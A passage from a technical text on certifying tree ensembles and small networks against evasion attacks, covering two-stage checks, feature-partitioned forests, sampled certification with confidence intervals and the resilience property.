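Calzavara and colleagues suggest running Box first and Polka only on the instances that Box flags. For the House network and the L∞ attacker, Box takes 0.02 seconds per instance and flags 392 of 2,161. Polka takes 1.74 seconds per instance, so running it only on the flagged ones would cut the total time from about an hour to 12 minutes. This loses no precision because Box is sound.

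The 12 minutes are calculated on the assumption that the flagged instances take Polka an average amount of time. They probably take longer, since an attacker who can switch more neurons on or off creates more branches. But an instance that the network mislabels without any attack needs no analysis. If the network mislabels a tenth of the test set, as the House network did in the main experiments, only about 176 instances would be left for Polka, and the total would be around 6 minutes.

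Two-stage checking saves little time when the first check leaves most instances unresolved or is not much faster than the second. Both problems could arise with rewriting rules. Box ignores the shared budget, so it would leave more instances unresolved. On the House tree at a budget of 10, Polka takes only about four times as long as Box, so the speedup could be at most about fourfold. For trees facing an L∞ attacker, the second stage adds almost nothing, because Box alone gives practically the same verdicts.

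Cascioli and colleagues use a two-stage search to find attacks rather than rule them out. Successful attacks on a given tree ensemble tend to change the same few features, so their program first searches only those features, under a strict time limit, and runs the full search if it finds nothing. On ten data sets with 58,500 to 581,000 examples, the speed-ups ranged from 1.0 (no gain) to 7.2. On MNIST with boosted trees and an exact solver, only 2% of the examples needed the full search, and the running time fell from 20 minutes to 3.6. On a vehicle data set with random forests and a faster approximate search, a third of the examples needed the full search, and the running time fell from 43.6 minutes to 42.1.

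These speed-ups would be smaller for a classifier that resists most attacks. A safe example has no attack to find, so the program always has to run the full search on it. On the boosted ensembles, the program needed the full search for only 8% of examples on average, so at least 92% were open to attack. If attacks succeed on only one loan applicant in ten, the program needs the full search for the other nine.

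### Forests with partitioned features

A lender can also train an ensemble so that the fast first check clears most instances. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues do this in *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios* (2021) for an attacker who may change up to b features by any amount. They divide the features at random into 2b + 1 groups and train one tree on each group. Changing b features can affect at most b trees, so at least b + 1 keep their votes. They repeat this with new random groups to get a forest of about 300 trees. The method guarantees only that most votes stay the same, and those votes may still be wrong.

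To certify an instance, the fast check pessimistically assumes that changing a feature flips the vote of every correct tree that tests that feature on the instance's path. It counts those trees for each feature, treating increases and decreases separately, and adds up the b largest counts. If the sum is smaller than the number of votes the attacker must flip, the instance is safe.

For example, suppose the attacker can change b = 2 features, and the model has three rounds of five trees, with 12 of the 15 trees voting correctly. The attacker has to flip five votes. If income affects three trees and age affects three, the sum is six, so the fast check can't certify the instance. But if two of those trees test both features, the attacker can affect only four trees and the instance is safe. A second, slower check finds this by trying every combination of b features and counting each tree once.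 An exact brute-force search handles the instances that neither check certifies.

The table shows average times per instance on a breast cancer data set with 30 features.

| Features the attacker may change | Exact search alone | All three stages | Share reaching the exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 2% |
| 2 | 1.05 seconds | 0.17 seconds | 7% |
| 3 | 3,635 seconds | 36 seconds | 18% |

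The share of instances left over does not predict the time saved. If the remaining instances took the average time, the speed-up in the last row would be less than sixfold, not 100-fold. Most of them probably have a real attack, and a search can stop as soon as it finds one. In the first row, the remaining instances took longer than average, but the test set has only about 114 instances, so 2% is two or three patients.

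The checks fail completely if the attacker can change more features than the forest was built for. When a forest was built for two changed features and the attacker could change three, the true accuracy under attack was 0.65, but both checks gave a lower limit of 0. Every instance that the forest labels correctly then goes to the exact search, so the first two stages only add time.

When the forest matches the attacker, the fast check can handle many more features than exact search. On pairs of MNIST digits, whose images have 784 pixels, Calzavara and colleagues could guarantee reasonable accuracy against attackers who change more than 20 pixels, where brute force is infeasible.

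They did not apply this method to rewriting rules, but a budget does limit how many features an attacker can change. On House, a budget of 20 is enough to change all four changeable features, so the forest would need to split the data set's 19 features into nine groups. Each tree would then have only about two features, probably too few for accurate predictions.

### Checking a sample

If even the fast methods take too long, the lender can check a random sample. Cascioli and colleagues drew 10,000 test examples from each of their ten data sets, but on six of the data sets the exact solver for random forests reached a six-hour limit before it had tried every example in the sample.

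Suppose the analysis fails to certify a share p of n randomly chosen instances. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the certified loss on the whole test set is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table applies this to a test set of one million instances, using a certified loss of 0.18 and the Census tree's time per instance at a budget of 60.

| Instances checked | 95% interval | Estimated time |
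|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.156 to 0.204 | 16 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.172 to 0.188 | 2.6 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.178 to 0.182 | 26 hours |
| 1,000,000 | exactly 0.18 | 11 days |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many instances. 10,000 instances would be enough for most purposes. A lender who reuses one sample for six attacker budgets should widen each interval from ±0.008 to about ±0.010 to be 95% confident in all six at once.

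With sampling, the upper limit for the whole test set is no longer proven and holds only with a stated confidence. The lender also gets no individual results for the other 990,000 applicants. A sample can miss a rare weakness. If 50 of the million applicants share an unusual combination of features that makes them easy to attack, a sample of 10,000 has a 60% chance of including none of them.

However, a complete test set is still only a sample of future applicants. For the 2,917 Census instances, the same formula gives ±0.014 around a loss of 0.18, which is more than the 0.01 that false positives added to the Census network's certified loss. A lender who wants to predict losses on future applicants would therefore gain more from a larger test set than from a more precise analysis, if future applicants resemble past ones.

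### Instances outside the test set

A certificate covers one instance and one set of rules. With the small example tree and a budget of 10, the instance (9, 8) is safe, but (9, 8.1) is open to attack because two uses of the second rule raise x2 to 10.1, just past the threshold. A mistake in the rules can also invalidate the certificate for (9, 8). If each use of the second rule takes 3 from the budget instead of 4, the attacker can use it a third time and succeed.

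Requiring that no input can be attacked would be too strict. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that counterexamples are inevitable if a decision boundary depends on a continuous feature, because some inputs always lie just beside the boundary. An alternative is to measure how much of the input space is vulnerable. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) divide the space into cells at the ensemble's thresholds and estimate, within a stated error and confidence, the number of cells in which a change to chosen features can shift the output by more than a set margin. Their tool handles ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. But a cell with no applicants counts as much as one with thousands, so the result can't replace the loss under attack.

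*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues) proposes a property between these two extremes, called resilience. A classifier is stable on an instance if no permitted attack changes its prediction. It is resilient on a test instance if it labels that instance correctly and is stable on both that instance and every instance in a small neighbourhood around it. Resilience does not require correct predictions on the neighbours, because their correct labels are unknown. With a neighbourhood extending 0.2 in each direction, the example tree is resilient on (9, 7) but not on (9, 8).

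To show that the choice of test set matters, they replaced every test instance with a random neighbour and repeated this 100 times. For ensembles of seven trees, the share of instances that were both correct and stable varied by up to 0.07 between these test sets. The largest variation was on a diabetes data set, where 0.07 is only about 11 instances, but the share still varied by 0.04 on Cod-RNA, which has about 12,000 test instances. Single trees can do much worse. On Sensorless, one tree of depth 5 was correct and stable on 93% of the test instances, but the analysis could establish resilience on only 40%. The random neighbours exposed real attacks near almost all of the rest, so the analysis was not excessively conservative.

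Proving resilience requires an analysis that uses only the classifier and the attacker, not the test data, to compute the region of the input space where the classifier is stable. For the example tree and a budget of 10, we can find this region by hand. The tree is unstable exactly where it predicts −1 and either x1 is at most 7 or x2 is above 8. Checking whether the tree is stable on any instance then takes only a few comparisons, so a million instances take hardly more work than a thousand.

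For ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues start from the unstable regions of the individual trees. They discard regions where the majority vote can't change and split the undecided ones into smaller pieces. The analysis can stop at any time, because it counts every undecided piece as unstable. On the diabetes data, with eight features, nine trees of depth 3 took seconds and 17 trees took about 16 minutes on 20 threads. Raising the attacker's budget from 1 to 5 increased the time for 11 trees from about 12 seconds to 40. Preliminary tests on MNIST suggested that the method may not scale to 784 features.

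Their attacker draws on one shared budget for every feature change, but can change each feature only once and faces no preconditions. They leave rewriting rules to future work. ML-Cert could perhaps already cover neighbourhoods under rewriting rules, because its analysis of the attacker leaves the starting values open. ModelAnalyzer could let x1 range from 8.8 to 9.2 and x2 from 6.8 to 7.2, instead of fixing them at 9 and 7. With a budget of 10, x1′ would then stay at or above 6.8 and x2′ at or below 9.7, even with fractional counters, so one run would certify the whole neighbourhood. If only part of a neighbourhood satisfied a precondition, the analysis would have to keep more groups of traces, and each instance would take longer.
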